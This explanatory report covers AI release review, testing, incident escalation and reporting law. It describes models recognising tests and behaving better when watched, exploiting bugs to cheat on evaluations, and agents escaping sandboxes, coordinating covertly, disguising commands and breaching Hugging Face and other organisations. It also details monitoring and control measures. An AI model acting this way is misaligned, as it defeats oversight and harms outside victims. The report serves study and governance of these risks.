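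Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit the system's decisions. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. They suggested that users in the European Union might see less change, because Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products there.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed this account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He said people write rules in advance and the system applies them. For example, if every new product must delete certain data after a set time, software can apply that rule more reliably than busy employees, who may forget it. The system sends anything it flags, or anything the rules don't cover, to a person.

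Sherman's description makes the plan sound more reasonable, and written rules suit decisions that reviewers would make the same way every time. Katie Harbath, who worked in public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work, but people would still need to check the system.

The questionnaire is the weak point, because a team's answers can in effect assign its own project to the quick check. If a team wrongly answers that few teenagers will use a feature, the system may never apply the rules that protect teenagers. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, warned that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-ticking that missed significant risks.

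Audits can catch some of these errors, but a small sample may miss rare ones. In the invented example above, two of the 83 updates that got a quick check were dangerous. If auditors chose four of the 83 at random, they would have only about a one in ten chance of picking at least one of the dangerous ones. They would do better to focus on projects where a wrong answer would do the most harm, and to compare the team's answers with how people used the feature. Neither Meta's reply to NPR nor Sherman's explanation included an error rate, which would have helped settle the argument.

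In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer, wrote in a memo that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", according to a New York Times report quoted in The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Automation can improve safety if the remaining reviewers spend the time they save on difficult cases, but those cases may get no more attention than before if the company uses the savings to employ fewer reviewers.

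Social media features are also easier to describe in advance than AI models. A team usually knows whether a feature collects someone's location, but the people who train a model may not know that it has learned to deceive.

### Automated tests and models that recognise them

A developer can run automated tests on every version of a model, including small updates that would never get a full review. If an update weakens a safeguard that worked last week, the tests should show it within hours. But the tests can only catch problems that someone has thought to measure, and they become less reliable when a model can detect it is being tested.

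Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. In his 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, he described how models recognise that they are being tested. They reason about what the grader rewards and search for files with names like "grader.py", which might contain the scoring rules. The proportion of tests that models recognised rose from 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning (Hobbhahn, 2025). Models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it.

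In 2026, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol said it was being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. These figures count only explicit statements, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so the drop does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised tests less often.

Models that recognise when they are being tested can distort the results. Suppose two models break their instructions in 10% of real tasks but never when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 43% of its tests and the second recognises 16%, testers will see the first misbehave in 5.7% of tests and the second in 8.4%. The second will look worse, although both would behave the same way with customers. If either model recognised 90% of its tests, testers would see it misbehave in only 1% of them.

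Cheating can make measures of capability unreliable too. METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. The model often exploited bugs or used forbidden methods, such as extracting hidden code that revealed the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

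METR still judged that the model hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had detected misbehaviour and that OpenAI had told METR about it. But it warned that future models might behave better in tests because they had learned to avoid detection, and that checking this would require deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR said it didn't change its conclusions because of their review, though OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

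A developer could make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real tasks, changing them often and keeping some of them secret. It could also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, instead of relying on what the model writes. None of this fully solves the problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings.

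### Releasing gradually and undoing a release

Because tests can be wrong, a developer may want to learn from a small release before a large one. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, which it kept testing during a limited preview. According to Forkast, the model became publicly available on July 9, 2026, 13 days after the US government cleared it for release.

A staged rollout works well for common problems that users notice quickly, but rare ones are harder to catch. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, and 1,000 early customers have five conversations each. The chance that none of them will encounter it is about 60%. If a million people then use the model equally often, about 500 conversations will go wrong. The early customers may also be companies that the developer trusts, in which case the developer will learn little from the rollout about what criminals will do with the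 model.

Some harms develop too slowly for a short rollout to reveal. A person may take months to become dependent on a chatbot, so a two-week preview would end long before anyone noticed. The developer would need to keep following some early users after the general release.

If monitoring shows a problem, a rollback can stop more people from encountering it. The developer needs to have kept the earlier version, checked that it still works with current tools and decided who can order the switch.

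Rolling back a model doesn't undo harm it has already caused. It won't restore customer files that an agent deleted, or make stolen data secret again after the agent has sent it to another server. A company therefore has good reason to require a full review before it publishes weights, which it can't recall, or lets agents take irreversible actions, even if it reviews other updates more lightly.

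Companies can also limit releases with a failure budget. Google popularised this approach for online services in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by its engineers. A service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. A team that has used up those minutes stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. This gives the product team its own reason to avoid careless releases.

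An AI developer could set a similar budget for, say, confirmed cases of agents exceeding their permissions. If it allowed five minor cases a month, the sixth would stop all releases except safety fixes. Someone outside the product team would have to count the cases, because the team would have an incentive to misclassify them.

This approach suits small failures that happen often enough to be counted. A budget for helping someone build a biological weapon makes no sense, because the company would only learn that it had exceeded the budget after a disaster.

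### What software companies have learned

The best-known evidence that frequent releases can be reliable comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now owned by Google. Its researchers asked people who build and run software how often their teams released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes caused failures and how quickly teams recovered. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed four years of these surveys, with more than 23,000 responses. Teams that released more often also tended to have fewer failed changes and to recover faster.

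The book also reports that teams needing approval from an outside manager or committee delivered more slowly, but their changes failed just as often as other teams'. This seems to be evidence against outside review. The researchers recommended that engineers review one another's work and use automated tests to reject bad changes.

These were surveys, so they can't show that removing approval makes a team better. A company may have introduced an approval committee because its systems were fragile or had already failed badly. The respondents also reported their own results and chose to take part. The failures were mostly problems like outages, which a team can notice and repair within hours or days, so the surveys provide very little evidence about a rare event that could harm thousands of people.

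The finding is still a useful warning for AI companies, because a committee that spends ten minutes on a form can delay a release without learning anything about it. But specialists who spend three weeks attacking a model do a different job, even though a survey might count both as "external approval".

DORA's advice to make small changes applies only partly to models. When a programmer changes one part of a website, colleagues can often tell which other parts it might affect, but a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in every conversation. Making one change at a time still helps a developer find the cause of a problem afterwards. If a model starts to deceive users after the developer introduces four new scoring methods together, the developer has to work out which one was responsible.

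Engineers of safety-critical software have also tried to combine short cycles with formal checks. Scrum is a popular method that divides work into short "sprints". Norwegian researchers developed a version called SafeScrum to fit IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as fire alarms. The team analyses hazards and sets the main safety requirements outside the sprints. During each sprint, it writes and tests part of the software and records which test covers each requirement. An independent assessor can follow the work as it progresses, which makes a serious objection at the end less likely.

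QUMAS, an Irish company, used a similar approach for software it sold to regulated businesses. Its quality staff checked compliance during each sprint, a practice that Brian Fitzgerald and colleagues described in 2013 as "continuous compliance". These case studies show that short cycles and detailed safety records can coexist, but they don't compare accident rates with those of slower projects.

Both approaches depend on knowing what the software should do. A fire alarm's designers can require it to sound within a set number of seconds of detecting smoke, then test whether it does. Nobody can write an equally complete list of what a general AI agent should and shouldn't do for every customer. The systems around the model are easier to specify. Engineers can require that a training computer has no route to the internet, that an agent can't spend money without approval and that a stop command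 works within a set time. An AI developer could check these requirements in every release cycle, much as SafeScrum does, and save its slower expert reviews for the model.

### Testing before internal use

Most of these methods come too late to prevent harm during training or testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

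OpenAI responded by doing some of its testing earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, it added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, along with stricter isolation and monitoring. This protects the company's own systems as well as outsiders, but it doesn't address harm that happens during the evaluation or earlier in training.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the law should guarantee a minimum time for safety testing by requiring companies to wait a fixed period before using a powerful new model internally for anything else. The wait might start at 10 days and eventually rise to 90. It would cover a whole model family as soon as any checkpoint became substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

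The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights, and the waiting period for that checkpoint would then start. The hash would stop the developer from testing one version and using another. Training could continue during the wait, because pausing it might encourage developers to produce fewer checkpoints for testing. The auditor could allow early use of a particular checkpoint in an emergency, such as when the developer needs a corrected model to counter one already causing harm.

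Several checkpoints could wait at the same time, so a 10-day rule wouldn't limit a company to one new model every 10 days. If every developer had to follow it, the rule would also remove some of the competitive pressure to skip tests. But it would only guarantee time for testing, and a company could run weak tests for a day and leave the model unused for the other nine.

Another approach is to have outside testers assess models during training and internal use, rather than only briefly before release. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to do this. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI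 would notice.

Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September, because the evaluators won't have the same access as employees. Four months is still much longer than the week some evaluators had in 2025, and it should give Apollo time to follow several versions of a model, design new tests when a result looks strange, and check whether OpenAI's fixes worked.

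## How warning signs are escalated inside a company

A monitor or an employee can spot a problem weeks before it harms anyone, but the warning helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and can stop the work. In 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but testing continued, and more than six weeks later the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

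### From a signal to a decision

Escalation begins when software monitoring AI agents detects a warning sign or a person notices something odd. Someone then rates how serious it is and tells the person responsible for handling it, who contains the activity, makes sure staff keep the evidence and later decides whether work can resume.

Escalation gets harder when research teams run many experiments at once. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nobody can watch that many, so companies rely on automatic alerts, most of which may be false. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, or 100 a day (both the 10,000 and the 1% are invented). If a real incident happened once a month, staff would dismiss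 about 3,000 false alerts for each real one, and they might easily dismiss the real one by mistake.

Staff need to know which experiment produced an alert to judge how serious it is. An agent that scans a company's network would be alarming in the accounts department but may look normal during a hacking test. In the same alert, a security engineer might see a software flaw to fix, while a researcher who studies model behaviour might see evidence that training has taught the model to break rules. If each rates only the part they recognise, both may rate a serious event too low.

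Engineers may also not know whom to tell when one team trained the model, another wrote the test and a third maintained the server. An engineer who posts a warning in their own team's chat may not reach anyone who can stop the other teams' work.

Stopping a single experiment may not contain the problem if agents in other experiments use the same server. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, similarly discussed how isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Stopping everything is safer but interrupts teams that did nothing wrong, so a junior responder on duty at night may hesitate.

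Evidence can disappear quickly because many experiments run on temporary computers that the system deletes afterwards. Investigators can't always recreate an incident, since a model may behave differently the next time. Before restarting, the team may check that it has repaired the original fault without asking what else the agents could exploit.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models, running as agents, used a shared software service to exchange messages and reach the internet, then used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter parts of Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a review held only before public release wouldn't have covered it.

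OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, gives the fullest account of what staff noticed and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no escalation |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
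| July 4–6 | The shared service failed, and responders found that it had been compromised | They rebuilt it, revoked credentials and told its maker about the flaw |
| July 7 | | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
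| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI connected the two investigations and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21. In its first public statement, the company promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Responders to the July outage quickly fixed the flaw they had found, and the agents' early attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt service failed. But the agents kept looking for other routes, and soon after midnight on July 8 (UTC), within about a day of the tests resuming, agents were online again. They went on to exploit a different flaw.

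At the time, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although the responders who investigated the June 27 alert had found it eight days before the outage investigation began. If the leaders had known, they would have had good reason to treat the outage as a problem with the agents' behaviour as well as with the software.

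OpenAI was also somewhat lucky to discover the breach when it did. The July 19 alert came from activity inside OpenAI's network that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face's investigators traced the attack to it.

### Who knew, and why the tests continued

Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew by late May that its models were reaching the open internet. Some employees had seen this happen, but OpenAI hasn't identified their team or said whether the team told anyone else, so it isn't clear whether anyone with the authority to stop the tests knew.

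The researchers running the evaluation may not have known either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert them.

The June decision is the most puzzling, because by then responders had traced the alert to its source. OpenAI accepts that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could safely continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. This omission is serious because readers can't tell whether the staff lacked information, authority or concern.

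The independent investigation doesn't provide the missing information. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and mainly studied the agents' behaviour from July 7 to July 13. Their work didn't cover OpenAI's investigation process or the earlier incidents in training. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't confirm its account of what staff had done.

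Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The evaluations ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which relays press interviews. An anonymous employee told TIME that models had already escaped from sandboxes (isolated environments for running software safely) and that the company tried to fix the weakness each time.

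These sources are anonymous, but their accounts fit the timeline. The most likely explanation is that staff had come to see escapes as ordinary faults to repair, much as NASA's engineers gradually accepted signs of danger before the Challenger disaster. OpenAI's related explanation is that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Or responders may have been worried but thought they needed more evidence to interrupt an important test.

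Internal messages could help settle the question. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

The delay was especially harmful because part of the research model's training took place while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around its restrictions, which made it more likely to try again. An AI model can get better at exploiting a fault the longer training continues, whereas a fault in ordinary software usually stays the same until someone fixes it.

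### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's report describes changes to monitoring, training, incident response and the security of its research systems. The company previously monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write as they work, mainly when employees used them for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation, and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools.

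OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something concerning. The most serious alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour, who can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

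The new rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On June 27, the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it, whereas the rule would have required them to show that it was safe to continue. On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If the rule had covered that alert and staff had received it immediately, they would have had to pause the tests by 12:33.

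The pause still depends on people following the rule. In August, OpenAI was working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page. It was also building tools to find and stop every test of a particular kind, which would help when agents in many experiments share a problem.

If severe alerts often interrupt harmless experiments, researchers will press OpenAI to classify fewer alerts as severe, which could weaken the rule. Someone outside the research teams should approve changes to that classification and check a sample of the alerts that didn't page anyone.

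OpenAI is also centralising its incident response, which should deal more directly with what went wrong in May and June. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must take part. It will also set out who can pause work, isolate systems, arrange to notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

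The plan's proposed triggers for escalation include unauthorised coordination between agents. The message board would clearly have qualified, so the on-call staff in June would have had to refer it to a wider group. But the plan, as published in August, doesn't say who will have the power to pause a run. Requiring the research head to approve every pause would give much less protection than letting any responder stop a run first and justify the decision later.

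OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but it's easier to find a warning in old records once you know what happened. The September incident, which monitoring software caught within 15 minutes, was a better test of the new approach, although it involved one model using a network mistake, which is a simpler problem than hundreds of agents working together.

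### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its models' past work. It found that the models had broken into real organisations during tests dating back to April, which it had missed at the time, according to the Anadolu Agency report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and problems with the software that ran the models. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the test computers connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Breaking into the target was the assigned task, so a monitor that looked only for disobedience might have found nothing wrong, and someone needed to check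 whether the target was real.

The two companies therefore seem to have failed at different steps. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but didn't get them to the right people. Anthropic had records of the break-ins, but apparently nobody recognised what the records showed until the review. A better escalation rule wouldn't have helped Anthropic much until someone noticed a problem to escalate.

The review didn't find every incident quickly. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia on July 18, and the company didn't detect it for 72 days. Anthropic began its review that same month, so either the review hadn't covered this transcript or the first search missed it. Reviewing old transcripts is a useful second check, but an agent that contacts the police can cause harm within minutes.

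Such reviews also take a lot of work. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the OpenAI incident. It relied heavily on AI agents it described as "often-unreliable" to analyse this material. It also used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, partly for its own experiments. Its data still left out a small part of the relevant activity.

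Old transcripts may be misleading as well as incomplete. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately received. Companies need separate records like these, stored where agents can't change them, to check whether a transcript is accurate.

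### Federal guidance on handling incidents

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

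The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises human oversight or its operator's limits. The action can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the OpenAI team in May could have recorded the agents' internet access as a probable control incident without waiting for harm. The guidance also covers near misses.

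The agencies ask companies to prepare severity scores for both kinds of event, but they leave the details of scoring to future work. A company might use level 1 for a blocked attempt to leave a test, level 2 for an agent that enters another internal system, and level 3 for one that reaches the internet. Each level should require a specific response. What the OpenAI team saw in May would have been level 3 on this invented scale, and an on-call engineer wouldn't have had to decide alone whether it mattered.

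Companies should also run drills. A good drill could place a convincing warning in the monitoring system at 3 a.m. and measure how long someone takes to stop the test. It might reveal that the person on duty can't reach the model's owner or doesn't have permission to shut the model down. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The guidance therefore recommends automatically shutting down affected runs and pausing similar agents.

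Another practice is to give outsiders a channel for reporting incidents. This might have helped in July, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in their evidence. It isn't public when they found it or whether they recognised it immediately. If they had sent it to a staffed OpenAI address, the two companies might have compared their findings earlier than July 20.

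National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the evidence that the agencies want companies to keep, as far as an investigation needs it, including the model's weights and checkpoints, the test environment, network records and actions that the system rejected. People should verify the important facts, and companies should cross-check them with models from a different family, since a model from the same family as the one under investigation might have the same blind spots.

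According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance is that training or testing should start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. One risk assessment can cover several runs. This is sensible for a company with hundreds of similar experiments, but leaders could approve a group so broad that they overlook a dangerous run.

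Before restarting, staff should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown controls work. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and record what risk remains. A replay might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had already blocked the route it knew about. Staff also needed to let skilled testers look for new routes and ask whether the model's training had made it more likely to search for such routes.

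In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the guidance for concentrating on AI developers and neglecting the organisations their agents attack. The co-founder also objects that the recommended monitoring leaves out identity, meaning the accounts and permissions through which an agent acts. The author has a commercial interest in better security monitoring, but OpenAI's experience supports the second objection, since the alert that finally led OpenAI to the breach came from unusual identity-related activity.

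Companies don't have to follow the guidance, but National Law Review's article predicts that the guidance's practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. The article advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that some findings can stay legally privileged. That may encourage employees to speak honestly, but it could also keep the public from learning who ignored a warning. For its own investigation, OpenAI used outside experts it had retained to assist its lawyers.

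### Employees who raise concerns

If a manager dismisses a problem that an employee reports through the normal channels, the employee needs another way to reach someone who can act, without risking their job. Anthropic's anonymous route for reporting breaches of its safety policy is one example.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing some employees for reporting certain dangers, or from using a contract or company policy to stop them. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They can sue an employer that retaliates, and a court can award them legal fees if they win.

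The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the law's term for events that developers must report. A safety researcher would probably qualify. An engineer who maintains a shared server might not, even if they were the first to notice agents exchanging messages on it. California's general whistleblower law may still protect that engineer if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law.

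The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve very large harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. Someone who saw unauthorised internet access in May might have struggled to show such a danger. They would have had a stronger case if the company had broken a promise in its published safety framework, because that could violate SB 53.

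Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these employees. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

These rules help most when an employee believes the company is ignoring a danger. They wouldn't have helped much if the OpenAI team in May thought the internet access was a routine fault. The timetable is also too slow to stop an experiment. If someone had used such a channel on May 26, the first monthly update could have come in late June, and the directors might not have heard until August, after the break-in. An employee who sees an agent leave its sandbox needs to be able to page the incident team directly, and that team needs the authority to stop the run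 the same day.

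## Which incidents developers must report

Once staff have stopped a dangerous experiment, someone at the company must decide whether the law requires a report, and the answer can vary by government. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified European Union authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

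*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no consensus on what counts as an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Its working definition includes both events that harmed someone and near misses, but the laws that apply to frontier developers cover far fewer events.

### California's four categories

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. An event qualifies if it fits any one of the bill's four categories. The short names and examples below are invented.

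| Category | What must happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury | A gang steals a model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | A model helps a group make a nerve agent that kills 60 people |
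| Loss of control | Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | An agent running a warehouse ignores a stop command, and a forklift breaks a worker's leg |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | During ordinary coding work, a model falsifies logs to hide that it is copying its own weights to an outside server |

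Two of the categories depend on the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
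- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't explain how to decide whether a series of thefts is a "single incident." If an unsupervised agent committed 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no theft would come close to the limit. The developer would have to count them together only if the whole campaign was one incident.

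Property includes intangible property, so damage to data or software could count. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, a fall in a company's share price does not count. The definition also excludes information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute.

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion don't apply to the weights and loss-of-control categories, where developers must report an incident only if it kills or injures at least one person. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, SB 53 wouldn't require the company to report the theft unless it led to a death or injury. That might happen months later, when the harm would be harder to connect to the theft.

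The catastrophe category doesn't clearly cover a case in which a model helps someone make a pathogen that kills 12 people. On the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk becomes real only when the harm passes the limit, so the developer wouldn't have to report these deaths under this category. But a regulator could argue that the deaths resulted from a danger that might have killed thousands, and that the law doesn't set a minimum for the harm itself. A cautious company would report the event without waiting for a court to settle the question.

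Deception is the only category that requires no harm, though it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law doesn't say what the increase is measured against. A developer could compare the model with its predecessor, with the developer's last risk assessment, or with what the developer believed about the model the day before. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* leaves deception out when it describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have become real.

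The deception category excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This is sensible because testers often tempt models to lie, and a company that had to report every lie they elicited might run fewer tests. The exclusion doesn't clearly cover a model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of something else.

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, because its computing threshold applies whether or not outsiders can use the model. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing or storing a model, as well as from using it. California encourages but doesn't require companies to report incidents involving smaller models. Members of the public can also send reports, so an organisation attacked by an AI agent can report the incident without waiting for the developer.

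### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois use the same four categories, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions of catastrophic risk in all three laws as nearly identical. The laws differ mainly in how certain a company must be before it has to report.

In California, the duty begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company could argue that it hasn't discovered one until its investigation is complete. The Illinois General Assembly's bill sets a lower standard, and the duty begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) uses the same standard, but the duty can also begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

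Suppose a warehouse agent injures a worker, and engineers can't yet rule out a faulty forklift. If they find in the agent's records that it ignored a stop command, the developer probably has a reasonable belief and must report in New York and Illinois. In California, the developer has a better argument for waiting until someone has examined the forklift.

Because New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, it could leave out an internal model that a company trains and runs elsewhere. The New York State Senate text also doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. Unlike California and Illinois, New York doesn't encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

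### Serious incidents in the European Union

The AI Act uses the term "serious incident". The definition, which the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* sets out within the text of that article, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
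- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is much broader than California's. If an AI medical assistant tells a nurse the wrong dose and a patient dies, the system has indirectly led to a death, but the death might not be reportable under SB 53 because nobody has lost control of the model. Hiring software that illegally rejects older applicants could breach their fundamental rights without injuring anyone. The European definition also sets no amount for "serious" harm to property, so a company can't rule out a report just because the damage was below $1 billion.

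Two separate duties rely on this definition. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a group that includes the main frontier developers. It requires these providers to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

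The definition fits the second duty awkwardly because it refers to an AI "system", while Article 55 concerns models. A chatbot is a system, and the model is one part of it. If thieves copy a model's weights before the company has built the model into a product, no system has malfunctioned. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on what the terms mean, but only for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, confirms that the draft doesn't address the separate duty for general-purpose models.

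Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to track, document and report serious incidents across a model's whole lifecycle, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code's reporting schedule covers the outcomes in the Act's definition and adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks and the removal of its weights. A signatory would have a clear reason to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt. It must also report when it has good reason to suspect that its model was involved, even without proof.

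In 2025, OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign the code. But the code can't extend the AI Act to models that the Act excludes.

The Commission has also published a form for reporting incidents involving these models. The form makes clear that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal points out. This should make it easier for a company's lawyers to recommend reporting a doubtful case.

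### The federal definitions

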